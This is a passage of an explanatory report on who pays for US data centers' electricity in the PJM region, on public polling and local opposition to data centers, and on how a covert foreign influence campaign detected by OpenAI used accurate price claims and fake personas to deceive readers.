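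NERC first issued recommendations on computational loads such as data centers in September 2025. Grid companies' responses showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). NERC issued that document as a Level 3 alert on May 4, 2026, after its board voted for it in April. Level 3 alerts are NERC's most serious kind, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) described such an alert as an urgent call for specific steps. This one was the third in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026).

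The alert lists seven actions for grid companies, including better modeling and monitoring of data center behavior. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes a related danger, rapid swings in demand, which can occur when thousands of chips in an AI training run start and pause together. According to the update, these swings and sudden losses happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

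Although the alert is urgent, its seven actions are not mandatory standards, according to *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises energy companies. Grid companies had to answer 33 questions about the actions by August 3, but they face no penalty for failing to carry them out.

The campaign's claim that data centers strain the grid is best supported by these events, which have already happened, rather than by forecasts. Unlike in the blackouts a reader might imagine, the data centers disconnected themselves from the grid in July 2024 to protect their own computers, and the danger to everyone else came from how abruptly they did it. The same backup systems could help in a shortage if data centers switched to them gradually and on PJM's instructions. More tolerant protection settings would reduce the risk without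 new power plants by letting data centers stay connected during brief dips in voltage.

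## Whether operators profit while the public pays

The comic about subsidized data centers claims that ordinary customers pay more for electricity because of data centers, which is partly true in the PJM region, and that data center companies keep the difference. A household's bill cannot show whether the second claim is true, because the money passes through several companies after the household pays it.

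A data center company can also gain without receiving any money, if it pays less than the utility spends to serve it. State regulators are supposed to prevent this by following a principle called cost causation, under which each group of customers pays roughly what the utility spends on serving it. If a data center pays less than that and other customers make up the difference, they are subsidizing it. People who accept this definition of a subsidy still disagree about the amounts, mostly because they disagree about which costs a data center causes.

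### Who receives the capacity payments

E&E News' *Data center boom sparks sticker shock for PJM ratepayers* describes capacity charges as payments that go to power companies and that utility customers have to cover. Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) puts the charges at $63.6 billion over the last four auctions. A data center company can collect some of the money only if it owns a power plant or promises to cut its demand in an emergency.

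All sellers receive the clearing price, so any increase caused by data centers gives the owner of a 1970s nuclear plant as much extra per megawatt as the owner of a new gas plant. Sellers of the 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades in the July 2026 auction will earn about $62 million over the year, or 0.4 percent of the total. Nearly all the rest will go to sellers with existing plants.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favors renewable energy, had similarly predicted in *Building Data Centers Without Breaking PJM* that virtually none of the increase would pay for new investment. Plant owners can answer that higher prices keep old plants open and persuade investors to build new ones. Higher prices do help keep old plants open, though the effect is hard to measure, and they have barely begun to bring about new construction.

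The same article forecast that by 2028 expected data centers would add about $70 a month to an average family's costs. That now looks too high. FERC extended the price cap in April 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). At the capped price, the whole capacity charge for a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak is about $29 a month through May 2029.

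It is harder to say whether the auction subsidizes data centers, because they pay the same price per megawatt as everyone else. But in the earlier example of a one-price auction, the new data center paid only a small part of the cost it added. Moody's considers this a flaw in PJM's rules. According to Lichtenberg, the agency pointed out that some other American power markets make large new customers sign contracts that cover the cost of new plants. However, new customers push up prices in most markets without owing existing customers anything. A family that moves to a crowded town may raise its neighbors' rents, but people wouldn't usually call that a subsidy.

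"Cost shift" is probably a better term than "subsidy" for what happens in the auction. Households lose money because data centers arrive, but most of it goes to power companies, and the data centers get no discount.

### Transmission lines that everyone pays for

Data center companies gain more directly from the way utilities charge for transmission. A utility that builds a line recovers the cost, plus a profit on its investment, from all its customers over many years. This worked well enough when growth came from thousands of new homes and shops, but it works less well when one company needs the line.

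*Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe 2025), a paper from Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, traces the costs of one large set of projects. In December 2023 PJM approved $5 billion of transmission projects, citing power plant closures and the growth of data centers, mainly in Virginia. It divided half the cost among utilities by their share of the region's demand, and the other half by a computer model of who would benefit. It assigned about half of the total cost to Virginia's utilities and about a tenth to Maryland's.

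State regulators then decide how each utility divides its share among its customers. Maryland's three investor-owned utilities assign an average of 66 percent of transmission costs to households. If that percentage held across the state, households would owe about $330 million for these projects over many years. Martin and Peskoe acknowledge that the new lines also make the grid more reliable for everyone, and some of the $5 billion would have been needed even without data centers because power plants were closing.

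The subsidy argument is stronger when a power line serves only one customer. In 2024 Virginia's largest utility asked to build a $23 million project for a data center, and the state regulator's staff found that without that customer the project "likely, if not certainly, would not be needed" yet. Under the utility's existing rates, households would pay about half the cost.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, puts the cost of projects approved in 2024 to connect data centers to the grid in seven PJM states at $4.3 billion, on top of the capacity charges (*New UCS Analysis Reveals Billions of Dollars in Unreported Data Center Costs*, 2025). Many of the connections cost between $25 million and $100 million each, and they often include equipment on the data center's own property, according to the group's *Data Centers Are Already Increasing Your Energy Bills*. Data centers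 had to pay for their own connections in only 5 percent of the projects, according to Energy Central's summary of the findings, *The real cost of connecting data centers to the grid*.

News reports gave slightly different totals. Utility Dive reported $4.4 billion. Energy Central's headline, *PJM customers paid $4.4B last year for data center transmission upgrade*, is more misleading because utilities had only approved the projects and would collect the money over many years.

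The $4.3 billion is also the cost of the connections before subtracting what data centers will pay toward them. Suppose a connection costs $50 million, and the utility has to collect $6 million a year to recover that cost plus interest and profit. If the data center pays $8 million a year in ordinary transmission charges, it covers its connection and contributes $2 million toward the rest of the grid, which it also uses. If it pays $4 million, other customers owe $2 million a year for a line that doesn't benefit them. If it never opens, they owe the full $6 million. The group's figure is good evidence of how much other customers have at stake, but their actual losses depend on how much the data centers pay.

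Data centers can also reduce their share of the cost after they open. Large customers' charges often depend on how much power they draw when demand on the grid is highest. A data center that switches to its own generators during those few hours lowers its transmission charges, even though the utility built the lines to serve it at full power. The same flexibility would help PJM in a shortage and can reduce market prices for everybody. But as Martin and Peskoe point out, it also leaves other customers paying more of the cost of the lines.

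### Secret contracts with utilities

Most customers pay published rates that a state commission sets after long hearings. A very large customer can instead negotiate a special contract with the utility. If the contract price is below the cost of service, the utility can try to recover the shortfall the next time it asks the commission to raise everyone else's rates. The data center company then gets a low price, and the utility gets a reason to build more equipment, on which it earns a profit.

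Martin and Peskoe reviewed 40 state proceedings on contracts between utilities and data centers and found that commissions often approved them in short orders with little analysis. Utilities usually ask for the terms to stay confidential, and commissions usually agree. Few outsiders take part, because a household has little to gain from fighting one contract and cannot see the price. Commissioners also face pressure to approve a project that the governor may already have announced, and technology companies have told regulators that they might build elsewhere if rates are unfavorable. Mississippi has removed its regulators' authority to review these contracts.

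The paper's clearest example of a hidden subsidy involved Duke Energy, one of the country's largest utilities. To keep a big customer from switching to a more efficient competitor, Duke offered it a contract worth $325 million less than the existing one. Internal documents, which became public only because the competitor sued, showed that Duke planned to "shift the cost of the discount" to other customers.

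But the customer in the Duke case belonged to a group of small nonprofit utilities that bought their power from Duke, and was not a data center. The case shows that a utility can hide a large discount and has a motive to do so, which is enough to justify suspicion of secret contracts. It does not show how many data centers have received such discounts, or how large they were.

Publishing the contracts would solve only part of the problem, because experts disagree about how to calculate the cost of serving one customer. Suppose a data center buys a billion kilowatt-hours a year at a secret price of 9 cents each. If the utility's average cost is 8 cents, the data center pays $10 million a year more than its share. But if the utility has to build new plants and lines, and each additional kilowatt-hour costs 11 cents, the data center pays $20 million a year too little. Both methods are respectable,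 and a utility may use one to defend a contract and the other to set household rates. At present, outsiders usually know neither the contract price nor an agreed cost to compare it with.

Martin and Peskoe conclude that it is "all but impossible" to verify utilities' claims that data centers pay their own way. It is equally hard to verify that data centers don't. Martin and Peskoe concede that a data center could be overpaying, but they think this is unlikely because an overpriced contract would not attract customers.

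Other evidence suggests that undercharging was not widespread enough to raise bills nationally, at least through 2024. The EPRI study of state electricity rates found no increase in the average household's rate as data centers grew, which large hidden discounts should have caused. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (2024), the legislature's auditor, concluded in *Data Centers in Virginia* that data centers there were then paying their full cost of service, but it expected further growth to raise other customers' costs. Some contracts could still have badly undercharged data centers without noticeably changing the average, and neither study covers the building boom of 2025 and 2026.

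### State tax exemptions

Many states subsidize data center companies by exempting their servers and other equipment from sales tax. The exemption is worth a lot because the companies buy large numbers of expensive chips and replace them every few years. Virginia's auditor put the companies' savings there at $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

The state does not necessarily lose that whole amount. If a company would have built in Ohio without the exemption, Virginia gives up tax it would never have collected, and its towns still gain property tax and construction work. President Trump made a version of this argument in July 2026. He told governors and executives that places with data centers would be "rich", and that somebody else would take the money if they did not (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*). But if every state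 offers an exemption for fear of losing projects to others, companies receive it for data centers they would have built anyway.

Taxpayers bear the cost of tax exemptions for data centers, and it never appears on an electricity bill. This cost stays within the state that granted the exemption, while capacity and transmission costs cross state lines. A town in Virginia can collect taxes from a data center that raises bills in Delaware. Exemptions are also much easier to measure than discounts in confidential contracts, because legislatures vote on exemptions and auditors can count them.

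### Minimum payments for large customers

The most binding remedy so far is a separate published rate for large loads. It puts data centers in their own rate class, which keeps the cost of serving them separate from the cost of serving offices and factories. It also usually requires them to pay a minimum amount whether or not they use the power.

AEP Ohio, a utility that had received inquiries about 30 gigawatts of new data centers, proposed an early version. A data center would have to pay for at least 90 percent of its maximum demand for ten years. A company that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 40 would pay as if it had used 90. This discourages developers from reserving power for projects they may not build and protects other customers if the utility builds lines for a data center that closes early.

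Several states have since adopted rates of this kind. Ohio is one, according to Representative Bob Latta in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*. In May 2026, both chambers of Oklahoma's legislature unanimously passed a bill with rules for serving large loads, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *OK Legislature Advances Data Center Ratepayer Protection Bill to Governor* (2026).

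Once a commission approves such a rate, the utility can enforce it like any other bill. But the rate protects other customers only if it covers the real cost of service, because even 90 percent of a price set too low would not cover that cost. It also has no effect on the price in PJM's capacity auction, and it may not cover costs that PJM spreads across the region. Neighboring utilities objected to AEP Ohio's plan because, if AEP built lines for data centers that then used less power than expected, PJM's formula would charge part of the cost to customers in other states, whatever AEP's own rates required.

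Congress has tried to encourage these rates. On September 16, 2026, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). The bill would have states consider a federal standard under which data centers with a demand of 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the power plants and lines they require (Broadband Breakfast, *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers’ Growing Energy Demands*).

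States could consider the standard and then ignore it. Gold (2026) noted in *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* that Congress cannot force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Howland (2026) reported in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the Senate was unlikely to act before the November elections and expected the bill mostly to reinforce what states were already doing.

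### The White House pledge

Technology companies have also promised to pay their own way. On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Elon Musk's xAI signed a pledge at the White House to "build, bring, or buy" new power supply for their data centers and to pay for the necessary power lines, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They also agreed to pay for power and equipment utilities provide for them, even if they don't use it, and to make their backup generators available in emergencies.

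The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reads much like the comic, stating that Americans "should not be footing the bill for the benefit of private companies." The accounts posing as Americans had been posting about capacity prices less than two months earlier. The timing does not suggest that they influenced the White House, which was responding to the same widespread complaint.

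If the companies kept all these promises, they would remove most of the cost shifts that Martin and Peskoe describe, but nothing in the pledge compels them to. *Expose the Heist*, from the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank, calls the pledge "a pinky swear with no enforcement mechanisms". The companies promise only to "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates, which utilities and state regulators must also agree to. The pledge could still matter where a company applies for a special contract, because opponents can cite its signature and ask to see the terms.

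In July the White House extended the pledge to states, utilities and developers. Boak and Daly reported that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities, had signed by then. The governors agreed to carry out the principles "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions", which leaves them wide discretion. Only four of them, from Indiana, Ohio, Tennessee and West Virginia, govern states in PJM's territory. The governors of Maryland and Virginia did not sign.

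Even if every company keeps the pledge, households will still owe the charges from capacity auctions that PJM has already held. New plants that the companies pay for could lower future capacity prices.

### PJM's special purchase of power

PJM's planned "backstop" purchase is the remedy aimed most directly at the capacity shortage. In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked for an emergency auction to pay for new power plants, with large customers covering the cost. PJM would contract for new supply for up to 15 years, outside the ordinary capacity auction, so that existing plants would not also receive a high price meant for new ones.

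PJM had intended to take offers from September 30 to October 21. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that FERC approved only part of the plan on September 29, mainly because of concerns about who would pay, and that PJM postponed the purchase. PJM says the order "largely accepted" its proposal but suspended it for five months. The Trump administration sided with FERC. In *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026), the Department of Energy urged PJM to protect households and businesses "from subsidizing large loads".

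PJM filed a revised plan on October 29, and FERC does not appear to have ruled on it by early December. Under it, PJM would take offers in March 2027 and publish the results on May 10. It would pay an average of no more than $555 per megawatt-day, almost exactly the price it estimates the July auction would have reached without the cap. At that price, buying the original 6,800 megawatts would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. If the purchase shrinks to 630 megawatts, as the Jefferies analysts thought possible, it would cost about $130 million a year.

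Under the plan, PJM would charge utilities and other electricity suppliers in proportion to the growth of large loads in their areas between the summer of 2026 and the 2028/29 forecast. Those suppliers would then have to recover the money from the data centers under state rules. Descriptions of the plan as a bill for data centers leave out this step. PJM said the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers, according to *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026). In a state without suitable rates for large loads, households could still end up paying.

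NRDC's *Trump Wants PJM to Give the Gas Industry a Multibillion Gift* raised this objection before PJM filed its first plan. The group wanted PJM to buy power only for utilities and data center companies that asked for it, so that those who claimed to need it would pay. It also warned that 15-year contracts could leave customers paying for gas plants into the 2040s, whether or not the data centers were built. NRDC opposes new gas plants generally, but this warning applies to any kind of plant, and utilities' recent cuts to their forecasts make it more persuasive. The revised plan allocates costs more precisely than a charge on all customers would, but it still relies on a forecast and on state regulators.

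### How much of the slogan is true

Customers in the PJM region do pay part of the cost of data centers' growth, so "We foot the bill" is accurate in that sense. But data centers also pay for capacity and transmission, so the phrase is wrong if it means that they pay nothing.

The word "subsidized" is accurate for sales tax exemptions, although taxpayers fund them and the comic was about ratepayers. It is also fair when a grid connection serves only one data center and the company pays less than the connection costs. Whether the word applies to capacity prices is disputed, and usually nobody outside the utility can check whether it applies to special contracts.

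The money bags are the least accurate part of the cartoon. Most of the extra money households pay because of data centers goes to the owners of power plants, and utilities earn a profit on the new lines. Data center companies gain from tax exemptions and from grid connections that other people help pay for, but no published figures show how much of their profit comes from costs shifted to the public.

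## The local opposition the campaign drew on

Americans were complaining about paying for data centers before the campaign's first known posts. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2025 a resident named Lorraine McAvoy said in her local media that "the people, the consumers of the utility", and not the developer, would pay for a utility's improvements. The comic's slogan expresses the same complaint. But residents elsewhere in the country had many other objections, and they often mentioned another one before electricity bills.

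### Polls from August 2025 to autumn 2026

In the most useful series of polls, the research arm of Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, asked registered voters four times whether they would support a data center near where they live. Opposition rose from 42 percent in August 2025 to 51 percent in February 2026, 71 percent in May and 75 percent in August, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The exact May figure comes from Gizmodo's *Americans Have Grown Dramatically Anti-Data Center in Just Months, Survey Finds*. The question's wording never changed, so most of the 33-point rise must reflect a real change in opinion.

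A Harvard/MIT poll found more public support for data centers, partly because it was conducted months before it was reported. YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about a large facility "in your area" in November 2025, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026). Axios reported the result, 40 percent in support and 32 percent opposed, the following April in *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). In June, Axios called the poll "recent" in its story on OpenAI's report, although Heatmap's figure for opposition had by then reached 71 percent.

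Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey conducted from March 2 to 18, 2026. It asked whether people would favor or oppose "construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" (Gallup, 2026). *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71 percent were opposed, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear power plant.

At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that only 49 percent of respondents opposed new data centers in their area. Opposition had risen to 61 percent when it asked again between June 16 and July 19, according to the center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

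The 22-point gap in opposition between the Gallup and Annenberg polls in early 2026 comes mostly from the answer choices each offered. Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and about 30 percent did. Gallup offered only degrees of favoring and opposing, and 3 percent gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, 70 percent were opposed in Annenberg's poll and 72 percent in Gallup's. The last column of the table gives this share for other polls, including June polls by Reuters/Ipsos, described by EnergyNow (2026), and by Milltown, described in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

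| Poll | When | Who | Support | Oppose | Opposed, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | August 2025 | Registered voters | 43% | 42% | 49% |
| Harvard/MIT | November 2025 | 1,000 Americans | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | US adults | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | US adults | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Heatmap | May 2026 | 4,118 registered voters | 21% | 71% | 77% |
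| Reuters/Ipsos | June 2026 | 4,531 Americans | 14% | 57% | 80% |
| Milltown | June 2026 | Not given | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | 14% | 61% | 81% |

People who chose "neither" might not have split the same way if pressed. Still, the adjusted figures agree with each other much better than the headline ones do, and all but one of the 2026 polls show a large majority against. The exception, Milltown's, is hard to explain because 49 percent of its respondents wanted a moratorium, or temporary ban, on construction and only 16 percent opposed one.

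Differences in who answered the polls probably matter less. Heatmap polls registered voters, who tend to be older than adults in general, and Annenberg found that 57 percent of people over 64 were opposed, compared with 70 percent of those under 30. That could lower Heatmap's figure by a few points at most. Mentioning AI also makes little difference. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research described data centers to some voters as powering AI and to others only as storing and processing data. In the first group, 55 percent opposed building them nationally, compared with 51 percent in the second, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026).

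Polls published in the autumn range just as widely. In September a Decision Desk poll found 69 percent opposed to a data center near their homes, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The same month, Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) described a survey in which only 46 percent were opposed. But data centers still ranked last among the ten kinds of development in that survey, behind even a new power plant. Nearly half of respondents preferred to leave nearby land empty if a data center was its only possible use. The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed about 3,200 adults for its *Data Center Opinion Project* and found 65 percent opposed to a local data center.

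### Why people objected

In April 2026, Gallup asked people on its web panel to explain their views on data centers in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about local quality of life, including traffic and the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned economic harm. That last group included concerns about higher utility bills, the cost of living and the use of taxpayers' money, so fewer than about one in five opponents brought up bills.

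Bills rank much higher when a pollster mentions them. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 58.8 percent of 1,000 people said they would think about higher energy or water prices, compared with 50.4 percent for environmental damage and 43.7 percent for job losses from AI. The two results are consistent if most people believe data centers raise bills but have other reasons for not wanting one nearby.

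The Harvard/MIT poll supports that reading. Two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 58 percent expected more pollution, but nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the survey, compared how strongly each belief was linked to support for a data center. People who thought one would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support it than people who thought it would raise them. That difference fell by about half after he controlled for their views on pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. The Salata Institute reported that expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as anything else he measured.

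"Quality of life" is a vague category, though, and someone who dreads a higher bill might say that life will get worse. Sarah Hunt, who runs the right-leaning Rainey Center, thinks people object to data centers only because they are "opposed to paying for them on their power bill". Her group found that voters became more supportive when they heard about policies such as the White House pledge, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills* (2026). That shows that bills matter to some voters, but not that they matter more than noise or land. The pledge might also have reassured people about the companies.

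A third ranking comes from Heatmap's review of contested projects. Water was the most common complaint, appearing in more than 40 percent of cases, followed by energy use, electricity prices and noise, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. Opponents made these arguments in public, where a threat to the local water supply may persuade a zoning board more than an auction price the board cannot control.

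Distrust of technology companies is harder to rank because people seldom state it as a separate complaint. Researchers at the University of Virginia compared data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants in an experiment. They concluded in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. Secrecy adds to the distrust. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, Gutierrez (2026) identified a lack of transparency as a key local concern across his case studies.

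But dislike of AI cannot easily explain why opposition grew so fast. Between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while expectations about AI's effect on the country barely changed. Opposition was also similar among heavy users of AI (60 percent) and people who never used it (64 percent).

In August 2025, 28 percent of voters in Heatmap's poll blamed new data centers "a lot" for rising power costs, and by May 2026 more than half did. Data centers rose from near the bottom of a list of about a dozen causes to the top. They led the list in every region except the West, where they trailed the oil and gas industry by one point, even though the evidence that they raise prices is weak in some of those regions.

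### Disputes in Virginia, Oregon and New York

In Bren Mar, a neighborhood in Fairfax County, Virginia, residents organized against a $165 million data center and persuaded the county to defer it indefinitely in November 2022. The developer, Starwood Capital, applied again in February 2024 and won initial approval that September. Opposition then focused on power lines, because the utility, Dominion Energy, would have to build a substation and transmission lines near homes. At a public hearing that December, residents objected to living beside the lines, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* (2025). This complaint does not appear in the campaign's published posts.

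Opponents elsewhere in Virginia had already joined forces. In Prince William County, where developers planned a $24.7 billion complex near historic sites, activists filed at least three lawsuits and listed strain on the power grid among their concerns. A local group helped form the Virginia Data Center Reform Coalition with the Sierra Club and others (Route Fifty, *Report highlights community pushback stalling $64 billion in data center development nationwide*, 2025). In November 2024, voters in Warrenton removed every town council member who had supported a proposed Amazon data center.

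In Cascade Locks, Oregon, far outside the PJM region, residents worried that a proposed $100 million data center would raise their utility rates, and they doubted the developer's credibility. In June 2023 they recalled two port officials who had supported the project, and the port authority dropped it the next month. The posts that Darren Linvill found appeared two and a half years later.

At an August 2026 event in Oneonta, New York, which is also outside PJM, resident Geoff Doyle blamed the state's roughly 135 data centers for higher utility bills. NationofChange reported that his own bill had risen from $250.13 in October 2025 to $528.57 in July 2026. More than 700 residents had signed a petition supporting a ban on data centers in the town. Doyle's figures show how someone can reach the campaign's conclusion from his own bills, but they are poor evidence about data centers because people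 usually run their air conditioners in July and not in October.

These disputes do not closely follow party lines. New Florence, Missouri, has fewer than 1,000 residents and is in a solidly Republican county. In the spring of 2026, the Republican governor celebrated a $15 billion Google project there while locals were suing the county over an Amazon data center planned across from the Google site, according to Heatmap.

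### Counts of blocked and delayed projects

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition through local news, government filings, petitions and social media. It counts a project as blocked if officials refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to opposition, and as delayed if the project is behind schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. Its first report, researched from May 2024 to March 2025, found $18 billion of blocked projects and $46 billion of delayed ones over two years, and 142 opposition groups in 24 states.

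The Prince William complex and a $14 billion proposal in Arizona made up more than half of the $64 billion. The Arizona developer withdrew in May 2024 and announced a similar project in the same area three months later, but Data Center Watch counts the second as a new project and the first as blocked. It also warns that delays often have several causes, including permits and power supply. The dollar totals therefore roughly indicate how much investment faced opposition, but they overstate how much opponents stopped.

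Later totals grew quickly. Data Center Watch's *Data center opposition has consolidated* values the projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $152 billion in one passage and at least $156 billion in another. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) gives about $130 billion across at least 75 projects for the first three months of 2026 alone. The number of active groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833. Some of that growth may reflect a more thorough search, which, according to Exponent (2025), combines AI tools with human analysts. Data Center Watch's funder, 10a Labs, does research for AI companies, and Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports, so it has a commercial reason to make the risk look large.

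Heatmap's count is narrower and probably more reliable, because it includes only projects that developers or officials cancelled after local opposition. Heatmap counted two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Gizmodo reported that at least 99 of 770 planned projects faced local opponents. Opposition was growing fast before 2026 by either method.

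### What the campaign chose, and when

The known subjects of the campaign's data center posts are much narrower than this range of complaints. The posts that OpenAI and X described all concern electricity and who profits from it. Neither company mentioned posts about water, noise, farmland or jobs lost to AI, though both published only a small selection.

Electricity was a convenient theme for people working from China because anyone can read about a capacity auction online, whereas a complaint about noise requires a particular data center and somebody who lives near it. Higher prices can also affect people who have never seen a data center, including many of the opponents. In Milltown's poll, only 8 percent of those opposed knew of one near their home. But two-thirds of the Harvard/MIT sample already believed the campaign's message in November 2025, so its operators had fewer people left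 to persuade.

By the time of the campaign, in late 2025 and early 2026, voters in Oregon and Virginia had removed officials over data centers, the Virginia coalition was more than two years old, and developers had cancelled dozens of projects. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told reporters, "The debate existed already". The campaign cannot have started an opposition that was already winning elections. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, likewise attributes the opposition to American media coverage and ordinary land-use politics. Other possible foreign activity, such as the alleged Chinese funding of some opponents, has to be judged separately.

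The order of events is much weaker evidence of why opposition kept growing. Heatmap's largest jump, 20 points, came between February and May 2026, after the January posts. Opinion may also have been easy to move when the campaign began. On December 17, 2025, the day PJM announced its auction results, *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reported that most ordinary people were barely paying attention to the issue. Timing alone cannot separate the effect of a few cartoons from that of an expensive winter, hundreds of new local groups and heavy news coverage.

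Change Research polled voters about building data centers nationally both before and after the posts, which allows a partial check on whether the posts increased opposition. Opposition rose from 14 percent in March 2025 to 42 percent in December, or about three points a month, then slightly more slowly to 53 percent by April 2026. Three readings are too few to rule out a small effect, but they show no acceleration after January.

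## How a covert campaign deceives with accurate claims

The operators of the data center campaign took their material about electricity from news reports, and much of what they posted was accurate for the PJM region. They still deceived people, because a social media post with an accurate price can mislead readers about who is speaking, where the material came from and how many other people agree.

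### The parts of a post

The comic strip that imitated a Maryland news outlet is a good example to analyze. Alethea, a Washington company that monitors online threats for businesses, describes the strip in *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) as blaming data centers for soaring electricity bills. The table separates the messages a reader would have taken from it.

| Part | What the strip conveyed | Accurate? |
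|---|---|---|
| Fact | Capacity prices are high and households pay them | Yes, in the PJM region |
| Scope | A Maryland family is already shocked by its bill | Partly, because the latest auction price had not reached bills |
| Blame | A tycoon with bags of cash is responsible | Partly, because data centers raised demand but power plant owners received most of the money |
| Publisher | A Maryland news outlet drew it | No |
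| Speaker | An American who pays these bills posted it | No, as far as OpenAI could tell |
| Number of voices | Unconnected people share the complaint | No, because one team probably ran the accounts |

A fact-checker who looked only at the auction price would have found no error. Readers could check that price against PJM's results and, with more effort, check the claims about its scope and who was to blame. But they had almost no way to learn who was behind the posts, because that required OpenAI's records of its users or X's records of its accounts.

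Each part can be wrong even when the others are right. If a real woman in Oregon had posted the strip as a comment on her own bill, the speaker would have been genuine, but the scope would have been badly wrong.

The number of accounts is the easiest part of the deception to overlook. Any one of the 59 accounts Darren Linvill identified might have belonged to a sincere householder. Together they falsely suggested that dozens of Americans had each noticed a capacity auction and become angry about it.

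### Disinformation and malinformation

Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, defines the two most common terms. Disinformation is false content deliberately created and spread to mislead or manipulate. Malinformation is truthful but damaging information shared with intent to harm. Richards adds that many definitions also require the sharer to exaggerate the information, manipulate it or take it out of context.

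The strip's publisher and the accounts' profiles were false, but the capacity price was accurate. If "disinformation" includes lies about who is speaking, the campaign was disinformation from its first post. If the term covers only lies about the subject, most of the published material does not qualify.

"Covert influence operation" is the more useful term because it describes what the operators did, whether or not their claims were true. "Malinformation" also covers accurate claims, but it depends on a motive that outsiders can only infer. OpenAI published no document in which the operators said whom they wanted to harm, and the contractor may just have been filling an order. The word is also too broad. A Fairfax County resident who posts the same auction result to help stop a nearby project is sharing a damaging truth with intent to harm the developer, but nobody should call that propaganda.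 Unlike the contractor, she is who she appears to be, and the definition of malinformation leaves out that difference.

### Invented victims of ChatGPT

The other group that OpenAI banned, which attacked American tariffs, had ties to a set of X accounts that began posting similar complaints in late 2025. The posts claimed that someone had compromised the users' ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI called these allegations "entirely false".

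None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI linked them to the tariff group by their behavior on X. The accounts repeatedly reposted the tariff group's material, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help.

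OpenAI was judging an accusation against itself, and its report includes no outside audit of its systems. But the accusation rested entirely on the word of supposed victims, so if those people did not exist, there is no evidence left for it. The data center posts are different because a claim such as PJM's $333.44 price is true regardless of who posts it.

### Invented articles about a data center in Armenia

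Storm-1516, a Russian operation, invented both news stories and news outlets to target a data center in Hrazdan, Armenia. Firebird, a US and Armenian company, is building the data center with support from both governments and the chipmaker Nvidia. *CopyCop Targets AI Investment in Armenia* (2026), by the security firm Recorded Future, which calls the operation CopyCop, documents three fabrications in the weeks before the planned opening.

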